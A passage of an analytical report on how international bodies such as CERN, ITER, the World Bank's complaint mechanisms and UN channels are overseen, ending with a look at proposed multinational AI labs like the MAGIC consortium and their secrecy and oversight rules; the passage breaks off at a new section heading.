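CERN and ITER run far larger and more hazardous machines than the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf does. CERN, the usual model for an AI consortium, collides particles in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that will burn tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. CERN writes its own safety rules and asks the French and Swiss authorities to confirm that its radiation rules are as good as theirs. ITER obeys French nuclear law, and in 2022 the French regulator refused to let it start assembling its reactor vessel.

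### Who writes the rules at CERN

CERN's legal status comes from its founding convention of 1953, a 1955 agreement with Switzerland and a 1965 agreement with France. It has the usual immunities, and national officials may enter the site only with its consent. CERN can therefore adopt safety rules that apply on both sides of the border, which neither host could do alone.

CERN's Director-General is responsible for safety, and managers are responsible for it in their own departments. A Health, Safety and Environment unit drafts the rules, advises the departments and checks their work. Its head answers to the Director-General, who also has an interest in keeping the accelerators on schedule.

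For radiation, the host states wanted more than self-regulation. France had made agreements with CERN in 1972 and 2000, and Switzerland in 1993, so two sets of arrangements applied to the same machines. Enrico Cennini, deputy head of the safety unit, told CERN's news service that the organization needed one framework because it was technically "a single entity". CERN, France and Switzerland signed a joint agreement in November 2010. According to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), a press release by the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), the agreement let the host countries monitor CERN while recognizing its special status.

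The treaty, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), came into force in September 2011. CERN keeps the power to write rules but must submit them for *homologation*, a written statement by the French and Swiss authorities that the rules give guarantees equivalent to those of their national law. The authorities must consider CERN's operating needs and interests when judging equivalence. CERN also submits its emergency plan, its study of radioactive waste and safety files for new installations, according to CERN (2019).

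The three parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities propose dates and subjects for visits, and CERN has to agree to the programme, though the authorities can arrange extra visits if needed. After each visit they send a letter with observations and requests. CERN must reply, but the treaty does not oblige it to do what they ask. It must report significant radiation incidents without delay, and it sends its workers' radiation doses to the two national registers. CERN can move radioactive material within its site as it sees fit.

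If the parties disagree, they first try to settle the matter amicably, then take it to the president of CERN's Council, and finally to a single arbitrator. The host states' strongest power lies outside this procedure. Either government can take measures to protect its national security, including asking CERN to suspend its installations. CERN isn't formally bound to comply with such a request, but it could hardly refuse because it depends on the host states for roads, electricity and fire engines.

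The agreement covers only installations that use ionizing radiation, which did not cause CERN's worst accident in recent decades. In September 2008, nine days after the first beams had circulated in the Large Hadron Collider, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, and about six tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs took over a year. CERN then ran the collider at roughly half its design energy until it had reinforced more than 10,000 connections. CERN's own management made this cautious decision, but the same management had missed the faulty connection before the accident.

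### Could the collider destroy the Earth?

In 2008 some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Theorists had calculated in 2001 that if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the collider to make microscopic black holes, perhaps one every second. Other people feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

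CERN commissioned two reviews. In 2003 six physicists, most from outside CERN, examined black holes, strangelets and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole). They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". In 2008 five other physicists updated the work: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann of CERN, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Their report went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists that advises the Council. Five committee members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the arguments in detail and endorsed them.

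The main argument is that nature has already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, strike the Earth constantly, some with far more energy than any accelerator can give them. When a moving proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is

collision energy = √(2 × energy of the cosmic ray × rest energy of a proton)

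The collider was designed for collisions at 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). A proton's rest energy is about 0.00094 TeV, so a cosmic ray striking a proton at rest needs about 100,000 TeV to produce an equivalent collision. The 2008 group estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at or above that energy had hit the Earth since it formed. These impacts, equivalent to about 100,000 complete collider programmes, have not destroyed the planet.

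This argument has a gap. The debris from a cosmic-ray collision flies on at nearly the speed of light, so a black hole with no electric charge could pass through the Earth and out into space. In the collider, two protons meet head-on with equal energy, so a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Mangano and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, dealt with this in a separate paper in 2008. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast, neutral black hole. They calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow under a range of theories with extra dimensions. In some theories, it would take longer to harm the Earth than the Sun will last. In all the others, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers can see and know to be very old.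 Their calculations assume that the black holes are stable, which few physicists believe. Standard theory predicts that they would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed.

The safety argument about strangelets was different. If strangelets exist, they should form most easily in relatively cool, dense conditions, and higher collision energies make the debris hotter. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States had been colliding gold nuclei since 2000 without producing any, and they were less likely to form at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

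Critics still challenged the Large Hadron Collider in American and European courts. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop American agencies from contributing to the collider until the agencies had assessed its environmental effects. A judge dismissed the case that September because the American share of the project was too small to bring it under the relevant statute. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner had shown no credible threat of harm and the American government did not control CERN. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused another group's request for an emergency order. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by a woman who wanted the German government to intervene, ruling that general distrust of physical laws was not enough to establish a danger.

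The critics had a better point about who had judged the risk. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked for CERN, and one of the five also co-wrote the main supporting paper. The Scientific Policy Committee's members did not work for CERN, but most were particle physicists, whose field had waited more than a decade for the machine. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson also pointed out that the reasons for confidence had kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. Physicists first thought that colliders could not make black holes, then relied on Hawking radiation, then on cosmic rays, and finally on dense stars. Each new argument answered an objection to the previous one.

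Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation may show that a disaster is almost impossible, but the calculation may itself be wrong, so the real probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When the first term is tiny, the second matters more. Suppose one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, however small the calculated probability. With eight billion people at risk, that is eight expected deaths. The three praised the thoroughness of the collider's safety case but did not think it should settle the question.

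One reply is that only particle physicists could do the work, and nearly all of them had some stake in the collider. Giddings and Mangano also published their calculations in full, so a rival with reason to embarrass CERN could look for mistakes. A better reply to Ord and his colleagues is that the safety case rested on more than one argument. For the Earth to be in danger, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, grow quickly and yet leave every old white dwarf and neutron star intact.

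CERN was right about the physics, and there was never a good reason to stop the collider, but its review procedure was weaker than its argument. CERN could have asked a national academy of sciences to choose the reviewers and to include astrophysicists and specialists in risk. This would have cost very little compared with the collider, and it would have answered the complaint that CERN was judging itself. The 2010 agreement did not solve this problem, because it gave regulators a say over radiation doses, radioactive waste and leaks, but not over whether an experiment should take place.

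### ITER's French licence

ITER is a treaty organization with seven members: China, the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 percent each, mostly by supplying parts. The founding agreement they signed in 2006 gives the organization privileges and immunities, but Article 14 requires it to follow French law on public and workplace health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. ITER (2026) prints the article in its annual safety report, which French law also requires.

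The French nuclear regulator treats ITER as an ordinary nuclear operator, and the facility is officially "basic nuclear installation no. 174". ITER applied for permission to build in 2010 with a preliminary safety report, which went through a public inquiry and a review by a standing group of experts. A government decree authorized construction in November 2012. A year later the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set detailed technical requirements, including several hold points, which are stages the project may not pass until the regulator agrees. ASN merged with its technical support institute in 2025 and is now called ASNR.

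The regulator inspected the ITER site five times in 2025. ITER also has an independent nuclear safety section, which reviews the engineers' work and deals with the regulator. It belongs to a department that reports to the Director-General. On paper the section resembles CERN's safety unit, but its findings are not the last check before a dangerous step.

### The stop of January 2022

ITER's vacuum vessel is a steel ring that will surround the fusion reaction and form the first barrier against the escape of radioactive material. Workers have to weld it together from nine 440-tonne sectors in a concrete pit. On 1 February 2021 ITER asked for permission to begin assembly. The regulator had a year to answer and refused a week before the deadline.

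ASN's letter of refusal, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), describes problems that depend on one another. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum ITER was supposed to design for. Neutrons make the surrounding materials radioactive, and ITER's radiation maps did not account for this properly, so it had not shown that workers would be safe. More shielding might solve the problem, but ITER had not finished designing the shielding, and the extra weight would rest on a concrete slab that had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. ITER's model of the building did not include this defect, the latest weights or an extreme earthquake.

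In 2014, ASN had let ITER pour the slab on the condition that ITER prove, before installing the machine, that the slab could carry it. If ASN had accepted an unfinished design in 2022, ITER might have discovered the machine's true weight only after welding the vessel into place.

Welding during manufacture had also distorted the edges of the first two sectors, so the automatic welding tools might not fit. ASN warned ITER against doing anything to these sectors that would be hard to reverse. It recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside contributors, before ITER applied again.

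In *The next step in ITER licensing* (2022), Gilles Perrier, ITER's head of safety and quality, correctly described hold points as a customary part of building any nuclear facility. But he wrote that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications", whereas its letter demanded a finalized design and complete proof that the design was safe. He hoped to provide key answers by the middle of 2022 and reported no effect on the schedule so far. ITER interpreted the hold point as banning only the welding of the first two sectors together, so in May it lowered the first one into the pit.

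### What the stop cost and changed

ITER soon had to take the sector out again because it had found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the magnets. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in 2022, said ITER had "no other solution but to remove it", according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. The shield repairs lasted from 2023 to July 2026 (ITER, 2026). Workers also rebuilt the distorted edges by adding metal and machining it to shape.

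ITER abandoned its schedule, which had set first plasma for December 2025. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) also lists the pandemic and uncertainty over Russia's war in Ukraine among the reasons. A 2024 plan schedules the first fusion of deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen, for 2035. According to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), the EU's auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion.

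The regulator caused very little of this delay, because ITER could not have welded misshapen sectors with cracked pipes around them, whatever ASN had decided. The hold point may have saved money, since ITER would have had to cut the first sectors apart if it had welded them before finding the cracks. But welding was still months away in early 2022, and the engineers might have found the cracks in time anyway. ASN had objected to the distorted edges and did not know about the cracked pipes.

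The clearest benefit was that ITER had to face its design problems early. ASN reported that inspections in 2022 had shown a "lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing defects, including those in the vessel. Since then ITER has reorganized its safety staff and changed its plans. It replaced beryllium, a toxic metal, with tungsten on the vessel's inner wall. It now intends to weld all nine sectors at once instead of in groups of three, according to slides by ITER's Becoulet.

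The most important change is that ITER now proposes to prove safety in stages. ASN had asked for complete proof, but ITER has since admitted that it has difficulty providing a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole lifetime. The first experiments would use ordinary hydrogen and then deuterium. The next stage would use tritium and expose the machine to about a hundredth of its lifetime neutron dose, and the measurements would support the safety case for the full programme. This is a sensible way to license a machine that nobody has built before, provided the regulator can still refuse the next stage once the money is spent.

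### Where ITER stands with the regulator

The hold point is still in force, though ITER may put vessel sectors into the pit. According to ASNR, ITER needs its authorization to weld the vessel and planned to apply for it in 2026. ITER also has to request changes to the 2013 requirements, because it wrote its original safety case for a different plan. After the 2025 inspections, the regulator reported that ITER had not finished reorganizing its safety work and was not taking adequate account of its many technical changes.

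ITER is still installing modules while it waits for the regulator's decision. It lowered the seventh of nine into the pit on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and it expects to install the last in the first half of 2027. Modules can in principle be taken out again, as ITER showed by removing one, but each one installed makes a refusal more expensive. ITER's members are betting that the regulator will approve, and the money they have spent will put pressure on it to do so.

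The regulator has already changed its approach on one point. French rules treated ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category meant for ordinary reactors, where high-pressure water strains the metal. The main strain on ITER's vessel comes from electromagnetic forces. In April 2026, after a public consultation, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) took the vessel out of that category. ITER must still send the regulator a list of safety requirements for the vessel within a year, set a limit on acceptable defects in the welds and pay an approved outside body to check the work. ITER (2026) expects the decision to help keep the project on time.

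### Speed, neutrality and credibility

Accepting French law slowed ITER down. It had to wait a year for an answer in 2022, and more than three years passed between Barabaschi's arrival and the decision to exempt the vessel from rules written for another kind of reactor. CERN can write its own rule for a machine that no national code covers and discuss it with regulators who must consider its operating needs. After the 2008 accident, CERN did not need outside approval for its plan to restart its magnets. But most of ITER's delays came from defective parts, which an organization with CERN's freedom would also have had to repair.

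ITER's arrangement is also less neutral. One country's officials can stop a project that seven members pay for, and ITER can challenge ASNR's decisions only before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. International organizations have immunity largely to prevent this kind of dependence. There is little reason to suspect a political motive in the 2022 case. ASN gave technical reasons, ITER confirmed the defects, and France had no obvious interest in delaying a project that brings it thousands of jobs. A laboratory with military or commercial secrets would give its host more reason to abuse this power, so founders who wanted hold points for AI training might hesitate to let one government control them.

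CERN's arrangement protects neutrality better than ITER's, because neither host can impose its law and an arbitrator settles disputes. But it is less credible, because CERN drafts the standard and agrees to the inspection programme, and the authorities that assess it belong to governments that sit on its Council and benefit from its presence. This does not show that CERN is unsafe, and its radiation record gives little cause for alarm. But when people asked whether the collider was dangerous, CERN answered with well-argued reviews that it had commissioned itself. ITER's neighbours, by contrast, can read a letter in which a regulator says that the design is not ready.

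## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The strongest check in these cases is at ITER, where the regulator can stop work on a machine that seven members are paying for. The weakest is the UN's process for the cholera claims from Haiti, which no commission ever met to hear. In the table, the IAEA row covers oversight of the agency's own inspectors, not its inspections of states. CERN and ITER have separate rows because their arrangements differ so much.

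| Case | Who can start a review | Who decides | Do findings bind? | Who appoints and pays the reviewer | Access to confidential information | Can an outside body step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more affected people, one director or the board | Panel reports; board approves investigations and action plans | No, but management must respond | Board appoints; Bank pays | Bank files and staff | Courts rarely; donors can withhold money |
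| CAO | Affected people or the CAO itself | CAO reports; board votes on management's response | No | Board appoints; World Bank Group pays | IFC files, sometimes slowly | Courts have so far declined |
| UN Ombudsperson | A listed person or organization | Ombudsperson recommends; committee or Security Council decides | Removal takes effect unless the whole committee or the Council overrules it | Secretary-General appoints; UN pays | Whatever governments agree to share | EU courts can annul European freezes |
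| UN staff channels | An employee | Tribunals rule; Ethics Office recommends; ombudsman mediates | Only tribunal rulings, and the UN can sometimes pay instead of complying | General Assembly appoints judges; executive heads appoint ombudsmen; UN pays | Investigators see internal files | No |
| UN in Haiti | Nobody, in practice | The UN's own lawyers | There were none | Nobody | None for victims | U.S. courts declined; Haiti could have raised a treaty dispute |
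| IAEA safeguards | Internal oversight office; occasional outside reviewers | Director General and board | No | Director General; agency pays | Auditors see files; outsiders see little | No |
| CERN | CERN's safety unit; French and Swiss authorities by agreement | CERN | Mostly not, though an arbitrator can settle disputes | CERN for its unit; the two governments for theirs | On agreed visits | Yes, on radiation |
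| ITER | French regulator | French regulator | Yes | French state | Inspections and safety files | Yes, the regulator itself |

Except at ITER and in the staff tribunals, the organization or its member states make the final decision about what happens after a finding. Most reviewers also depend on the people they review for evidence.

The cases also differ in what happens when the people in charge do nothing, which the table leaves out but which seems to matter more than most of its columns. If the sanctions committee does nothing about a recommendation to remove a name, the name comes off the list. ITER's welders must wait if the French regulator does not approve the assembly plan. The World Bank's directors authorize an investigation by staying silent for ten business days. In Haiti, by contrast, a claims commission needed the consent of both the UN and the government, so the UN could prevent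 one by not acting. The IFC's directors could keep the Liberian rubber report from the public in the same way.

### How often complaints lead to remedy

Several of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Better data exist for development banks. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 accountability mechanisms through 2022, including the Panel and the CAO. The researchers searched investigation reports, mediated agreements and action plans for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to prevent or repair harm. They also held 45 interviews about 25 complaints, mostly with community members and campaigners, and asked what remedy would mean to them and whether they had received it.

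The main analysis omits the European Investment Bank because it published too little about outcomes. Of the 1,796 closed complaints that remain, 255 (14 percent) led to a publicly recorded commitment, and only 174 (just under 10 percent) had a commitment reported as completed.

The study's totals vary slightly with how the researchers counted, which matters mainly for eligible complaints, those that a mechanism accepted as meeting its entry rules. The share of these with a completed commitment is 31 percent in the summary but 43 percent (193 of 448) in the main text. The 193 cannot all be separate cases, because only 174 of all closed complaints had a completed commitment. The higher figure includes complaints that mechanisms later merged, so 31 percent is safer to use.

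Only about a quarter of the closed complaints were found eligible, but more than 80 percent of those that completed an investigation or mediation produced at least one commitment. Accountability Counsel doubts that mechanisms apply their eligibility rules consistently and fairly. However, some of the rejected complaints must have been misdirected or unfounded, and the percentages do not separate these from the ones that deserved a hearing.

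Investigations and mediation also lead to different commitments. Investigations produced 169 of the 176 commitments to change a bank's procedures and 93 of the 94 to write or revise guidance. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash and 9 of the 11 to provide or repair housing. Complainants who want cash or housing should probably ask for mediation, if the company will agree to it, and those who mainly want the bank to behave better next time should ask for an investigation.

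Banks and their clients had completed about half of all the commitments by the time of the study. The completion rate was 69 percent for the Panel (284 of 412) and 50 percent for the CAO (277 of 553), but the Panel's higher rate may partly reflect weaker checking. The CAO checks whether the IFC has kept its promises, whereas World Bank management has mostly reported on its own progress. After a Panel investigation of the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, for example, management reported that it had completed every action, including five extra houses for displaced Maasai families. Residents told the researchers that 14 families had needed resettling and that the houses were inadequate.

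Accountability Counsel represents complainants, and its researchers did not prioritize interviewing bank staff. They reached most communities through campaign groups, so they probably heard too little from people who had complained without help. They counted only commitments from formal investigations and mediation, but the Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it, so the true rate of remedy is probably somewhat higher than 10 percent. Even so, most of the people they interviewed had not received full remedy. Most still said they would complain again, which Accountability Counsel takes as a sign of how few alternatives they had.

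### The task force's kinder verdict

The task force that considered merging the World Bank Group's mechanisms was more favourable. In a draft published in March (World Bank Group, 2026), its two members judged the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO by seven criteria, adapted mainly from UN principles on business and human rights: accessibility, transparency, predictability, fairness, legitimacy, contribution to the institution's learning, and contribution to remedy.

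The task force made a qualitative assessment, without scores, and did not present it as a formal evaluation. Its members studied the files of nine recent cases, interviewed participants, consulted outside experts and drew on their own earlier experience with such mechanisms. That experience made them well informed, but it makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

They found all three bodies effective overall and rated them high on transparency. Complainants generally thought investigations fair, though managers disputed some findings. They rated accessibility lowest. Neither borrowing governments nor the IFC's client companies have to tell people that the mechanisms exist, and the Panel's entry rules are stricter than those of comparable banks. The task force listed the Panel's need for board approval and its inability to recommend remedies as weaknesses in its legitimacy. The Panel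 and the CAO had both led their institutions to manage environmental and social risks better. They had also contributed to remedy, but the CAO achieved little where the IFC had already sold its stake, and the Panel could verify action plans only under restrictive conditions.

Both assessments can be right. The task force mainly considered whether each body carried out its mandate well, while Accountability Counsel counted how often people benefited from the process. Neither measured whether a board would accept a finding it disliked. The task force wrote that there was no crisis in how the mechanisms operated, and three months later the IFC's directors set aside the CAO's findings on Cambodia.

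The boards published the final report only after voting, so outsiders could not compare it with the March draft beforehand. The Bretton Woods Project published a complaint that groups supporting complainants had been unable to verify what had changed between the versions or whose interests had prevailed. It also objected that the staff of the three mechanisms, who knew the work best, had too small a part in the redesign.

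### Capture by management

Management's main advantage in an investigation is that it holds the evidence. The IFC's slow cooperation in the Bridge schools case may not have been deliberate, but stalling is a convenient way to weaken an investigation because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary administrative delay.

Managers can also decide how to classify a complaint. The UN's lawyers classified the Haitian claims as matters of policy, so nobody had to examine the evidence about the sewage pipe. IFC management tried something similar in 2023, when it argued that harm to microfinance borrowers lay outside the CAO's mandate. In both cases, the people arguing about jurisdiction had a stake in the outcome.

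Executives' control over appointments matters most in the UN's staff channels, where executives choose the ombudsman. CERN's reviews of the collider had a milder version of this problem, because the laboratory that wanted to run the machine also commissioned the safety reports.

Having the reviewer report to the board removes some of these problems, but cases can still move slowly and managers can still judge their own corrective work, as at Olkaria. It also leaves the reviewer more exposed to pressure from the member states.

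### Capture by member states

Member states have stronger tools than managers because they write the rules. The most direct is to narrow the mandate, as the IFC's directors did when they suspended the microfinance cases. The Panel has faced less direct pressure. Managers challenged its decisions to admit two recent complaints, one about cross-border harm, and took the matter to the board. The task force noted that the directors had the authority to tell the Panel how to interpret its mandate and had used that authority. An outside review in 2024 recommended simpler rules for admitting complaints to the Panel, but the board kept the existing rules in its 2025 resolution.

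The Panel's main obstacle was the need for approval of each inquiry, until the board changed its rules in 1999. In the Liberian case, delay was an effective obstacle. The choice of leaders can also be a means of control, even when the candidates are good. For instance, the new World Bank mechanism will be led by someone who made a career in a development bank. Some Security Council members refused to let the Ombudsperson's legal officer stand in during a vacancy, so pending petitions had to wait.

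Budget cuts can look like a form of capture, but this is hard to prove. The UN's cash shortage forced the Ombudsperson to cancel an interview and left ethics and ombudsman posts empty, but the cuts fell on much of the UN, and there is no evidence that anyone aimed them at the reviewers. A lack of money does not explain the Panel's small caseload. In the 2026 fiscal year it had a budget of $5.36 million and 10 open cases, and over the previous four years it had spent on average roughly 10 to 15 percent less than its allowance. The CAO had $15.15 million, 43 staff and 46 open cases. The Panel's rules seem to restrict it more than its budget does.

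Capture is hardest to notice when reviewers adopt the attitudes of those they answer to. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors came to share governments' reluctance to look for undeclared plants. The Panel may be a smaller example. In 1993 directors restricted access to it with entry rules because they feared a flood of complaints. According to the task force, the Panel itself now calls its role a "last resort" and warns that easier access could flood it with cases.

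The task force disagreed with the Panel. Complainants can already abandon other channels whenever they like, most comparable banks no longer treat investigation as a last resort, and management's own complaints service handles hundreds of cases a year. The Panel may have judged its workload differently, but it is odd for a watchdog to defend limits on its own power. In Devex's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*, the Bank Information Center gives an example of the harm such limits can do. It criticizes the Panel for declining to investigate a census project in Ecuador that, it says, had stripped Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people of social benefits.

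In the Cambodia case, the CAO reached an unwelcome finding and stood by it, and the board overruled it. That was not capture in the strict sense, but capture could still follow. The next investigators will know what happened to this report and to the director general who resigned over it, and they may choose safer subjects without anyone telling them to.

Boards do not always side with management, and the Panel was created because of a dispute between the two. *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall's study of why organizations adopt such mechanisms, draws on transcripts of the World Bank board's discussions in 1993, in which the American director welcomed the Panel because it would strengthen the board's capacity for oversight. Directors had just learned how little they knew about the Narmada dam, and they wanted a source of information that management did not control.

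The cases suggest that a board will protect its watchdog when the findings expose staff who misled directors or ignored their policies, because directors benefit from such findings. They benefit much less when a finding concerns a policy they chose themselves, as they did with microfinance. A mechanism that reports to the board is therefore well placed to catch managers who disobey the board, but not those who do harm by following its policies.

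### Independence, pressure and reputation

A review counts as a success here only if it changed the organization's conduct against its wishes. By that test, the clearest successes are the removals from the sanctions list, the stop at ITER and the Panel's investigation of the Ugandan road. Haiti and Cambodia are the clearest failures.

Formal independence does not explain well which reviewers' findings were acted on. The CAO had wider powers than the Panel, yet its findings on Cambodia failed while the Panel's on Uganda succeeded. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, yet the committee is not known to have rejected any recommendation to remove a name. Independence does not make anyone act on a report, but it probably matters more at an earlier stage, because a reviewer who fears for his or her job may never write a damaging one.

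Outside pressure has more evidence behind it. Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, scored 52 large international institutions from 1960 to 2018 on five-point scales for five kinds of accountability: transparency, evaluation, complaints from outsiders, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation. Institutions adopted stronger mechanisms when more international campaign groups worked in their field. A roughly 50 percent increase in the number of groups was associated with an additional gain of a third of a point in a year, enough to move an institution from the median yearly change to the 84th percentile. Groups based in the five largest member economies accounted for about half of this association.

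Lall also found that campaigners had more effect where governments could not easily watch the staff at work, as in lending, emergency relief or the design of economic programmes. This fits the Narmada case, where campaigners told legislators things the Bank had not. Campaign groups might also form because an organization is opening up, but the relationship became stronger when Lall used several statistical methods to allow for this. The study explains why organizations set up mechanisms, but an organization can set one up and then ignore it.

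The seven cases suggest which kinds of pressure work. Court rulings led the Security Council to change its procedure because EU governments could not lawfully enforce the old one. Donors' threats to withhold money produced the Panel. In both cases the decision-makers could avoid a specific loss by changing a rule. Campaigning without such a threat has done less. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) announced a protest by more than 100 organizations and experts against the Cambodia decision and called for a full action plan with deadlines. Six days later the CAO disclosed that the directors had told it to suspend its other microfinance cases.

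Publicity won the Haitians an apology, which was worth having, but governments gave only about 5 percent of the money sought. In Uganda, the Bank faced both press coverage and steady pressure from its largest shareholder, the American government, and it found funds for the girls. The comparison is rough because the Ugandan remedy cost far less, but it suggests that governments' willingness to use their influence mattered more than how bad the story looked.

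ITER doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Nobody had to campaign for the regulator's refusal in 2022, because the members had agreed in 2006 to obey French nuclear law. Pressure is an unreliable substitute for a binding rule, because it depends on whether a journalist, a court or a donor takes an interest.

The remaining explanation is that organizations police themselves to protect their reputation. The task force argued that accountability mechanisms support the World Bank Group's legitimacy and its legal immunities, presumably because judges and legislators find immunity easier to accept when complainants can take their claims elsewhere. *Waite and Kennedy* gives that argument some legal basis. Concern for reputation probably also helped in Uganda, where the Bank's president took a personal interest in the response.

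But an organization can protect its reputation by hiding a problem as well as by fixing it. The IFC's directors had a reputation to protect when they held back the Liberian report, and so did the UN when its lawyers told officials not to discuss responsibility for cholera. Lall's comparison of institutions also fits this explanation poorly. The International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization are as prominent as the World Bank, yet neither has a complaints procedure for outsiders. One of Lall's interviewees at the Fund thought it had attracted fewer campaigners because its subject was "drier" and "less emotive". Reputation seems to encourage self-regulation mainly when outsiders can already see the problem.

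Outside pressure therefore explains the creation of mechanisms better than the other two. Whether a particular finding survives seems to depend more on the decision rule, and most of all on what happens by default. Seven cases are not enough to settle this, partly because pressure and remedies both tend to follow the worst scandals, which makes it hard to tell how much the pressure achieved.

### What surviving mechanisms cannot show

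These cases come from well-documented organizations. The Panel, the CAO and the UN tribunals publish much of their work, and lawyers and campaigners have studied it for years. Organizations that never set up a complaints body leave far fewer documents about complaints. Lall's sample partly corrects for this because it includes institutions without such bodies. But all 52 were important enough for donor governments to assess, so the study provides little evidence about small organizations that get little outside scrutiny.

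The complaint statistics have a similar gap, because they cover only people who complained. The task force found that affected people generally struggled to learn that the mechanisms existed, and many did not know that the Bank or the IFC had funded the project near them. A low number of complaints may therefore mean that a bank does little harm or that its victims have not heard of the procedure. The share of all harm that these mechanisms repaired cannot be calculated, because nobody has counted the total.

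The figures also omit prevented harm, which probably makes the mechanisms look worse than they are. A project manager who moves a road away from a school for fear of an investigation produces no complaint and no commitment. Lall cites several earlier studies suggesting that accountability mechanisms make staff follow their own institutions' policies more closely. If so, a mechanism that provides remedy in one complaint out of ten may still be worth its budget. Researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without a mechanism to measure the harm it prevents, and development banks seldom leave a comparison group.

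Secrecy hides some successes and some failures. Ombudsmen settle disputes confidentially, the Ombudsperson's full reports stay with the committee, and the UN does not publish its settlements with people its peacekeepers have injured. Histories of the IAEA cover Iraq's secret programme, which a war exposed, but not the times when an inspector noticed something odd and the government gave a quick, honest answer. For safeguards in particular, there is no way to tell how many failures were never uncovered.

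## Proposals for an international AI lab and their plans for oversight

None of the organizations in these cases builds advanced AI. Researchers have proposed several that would, usually under the name "CERN for AI", but the designs have little else in common. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that he was not sure he wanted to keep using the term, because designs that share it could turn out so differently. Four groups of researchers have described their designs in enough detail to examine who would own the lab, who would vote and who could check it.

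### One lab with a monopoly

The most drastic proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work as well as people can. States would found the consortium by treaty and give it the sole legal right to develop advanced AI. Nobody else could train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Member states would require cloud companies, which already record the size of their customers' training runs, to block anything larger. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

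The lab's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs whose behaviour they could predict and limit. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Few organizations have promised anything as strict. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain who would judge the proof or how the member states would vote. According to a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight", and innovation would proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe.

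The rules on secrecy are much more detailed. Scientists would work in separate compartments, go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign confidentiality agreements backed by the threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. Strict security makes sense for models that a thief could copy, but under these rules a researcher might commit a crime by warning an outside regulator about a failed safety test. When the UN suspended Anders Kompass for passing on a confidential report, a tribunal ordered it to lift the suspension, but the MAGIC proposal includes no tribunal. Because MAGIC would be the only legal employer in its field, anyone it dismissed would have to change careers.

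A secret monopoly would also lack the outside experts who check other laboratories' claims. Physicists anywhere could check the calculations behind the safety case for CERN's collider, but nobody outside MAGIC would have comparable models on which to test its claims.

### Labs that depend on companies

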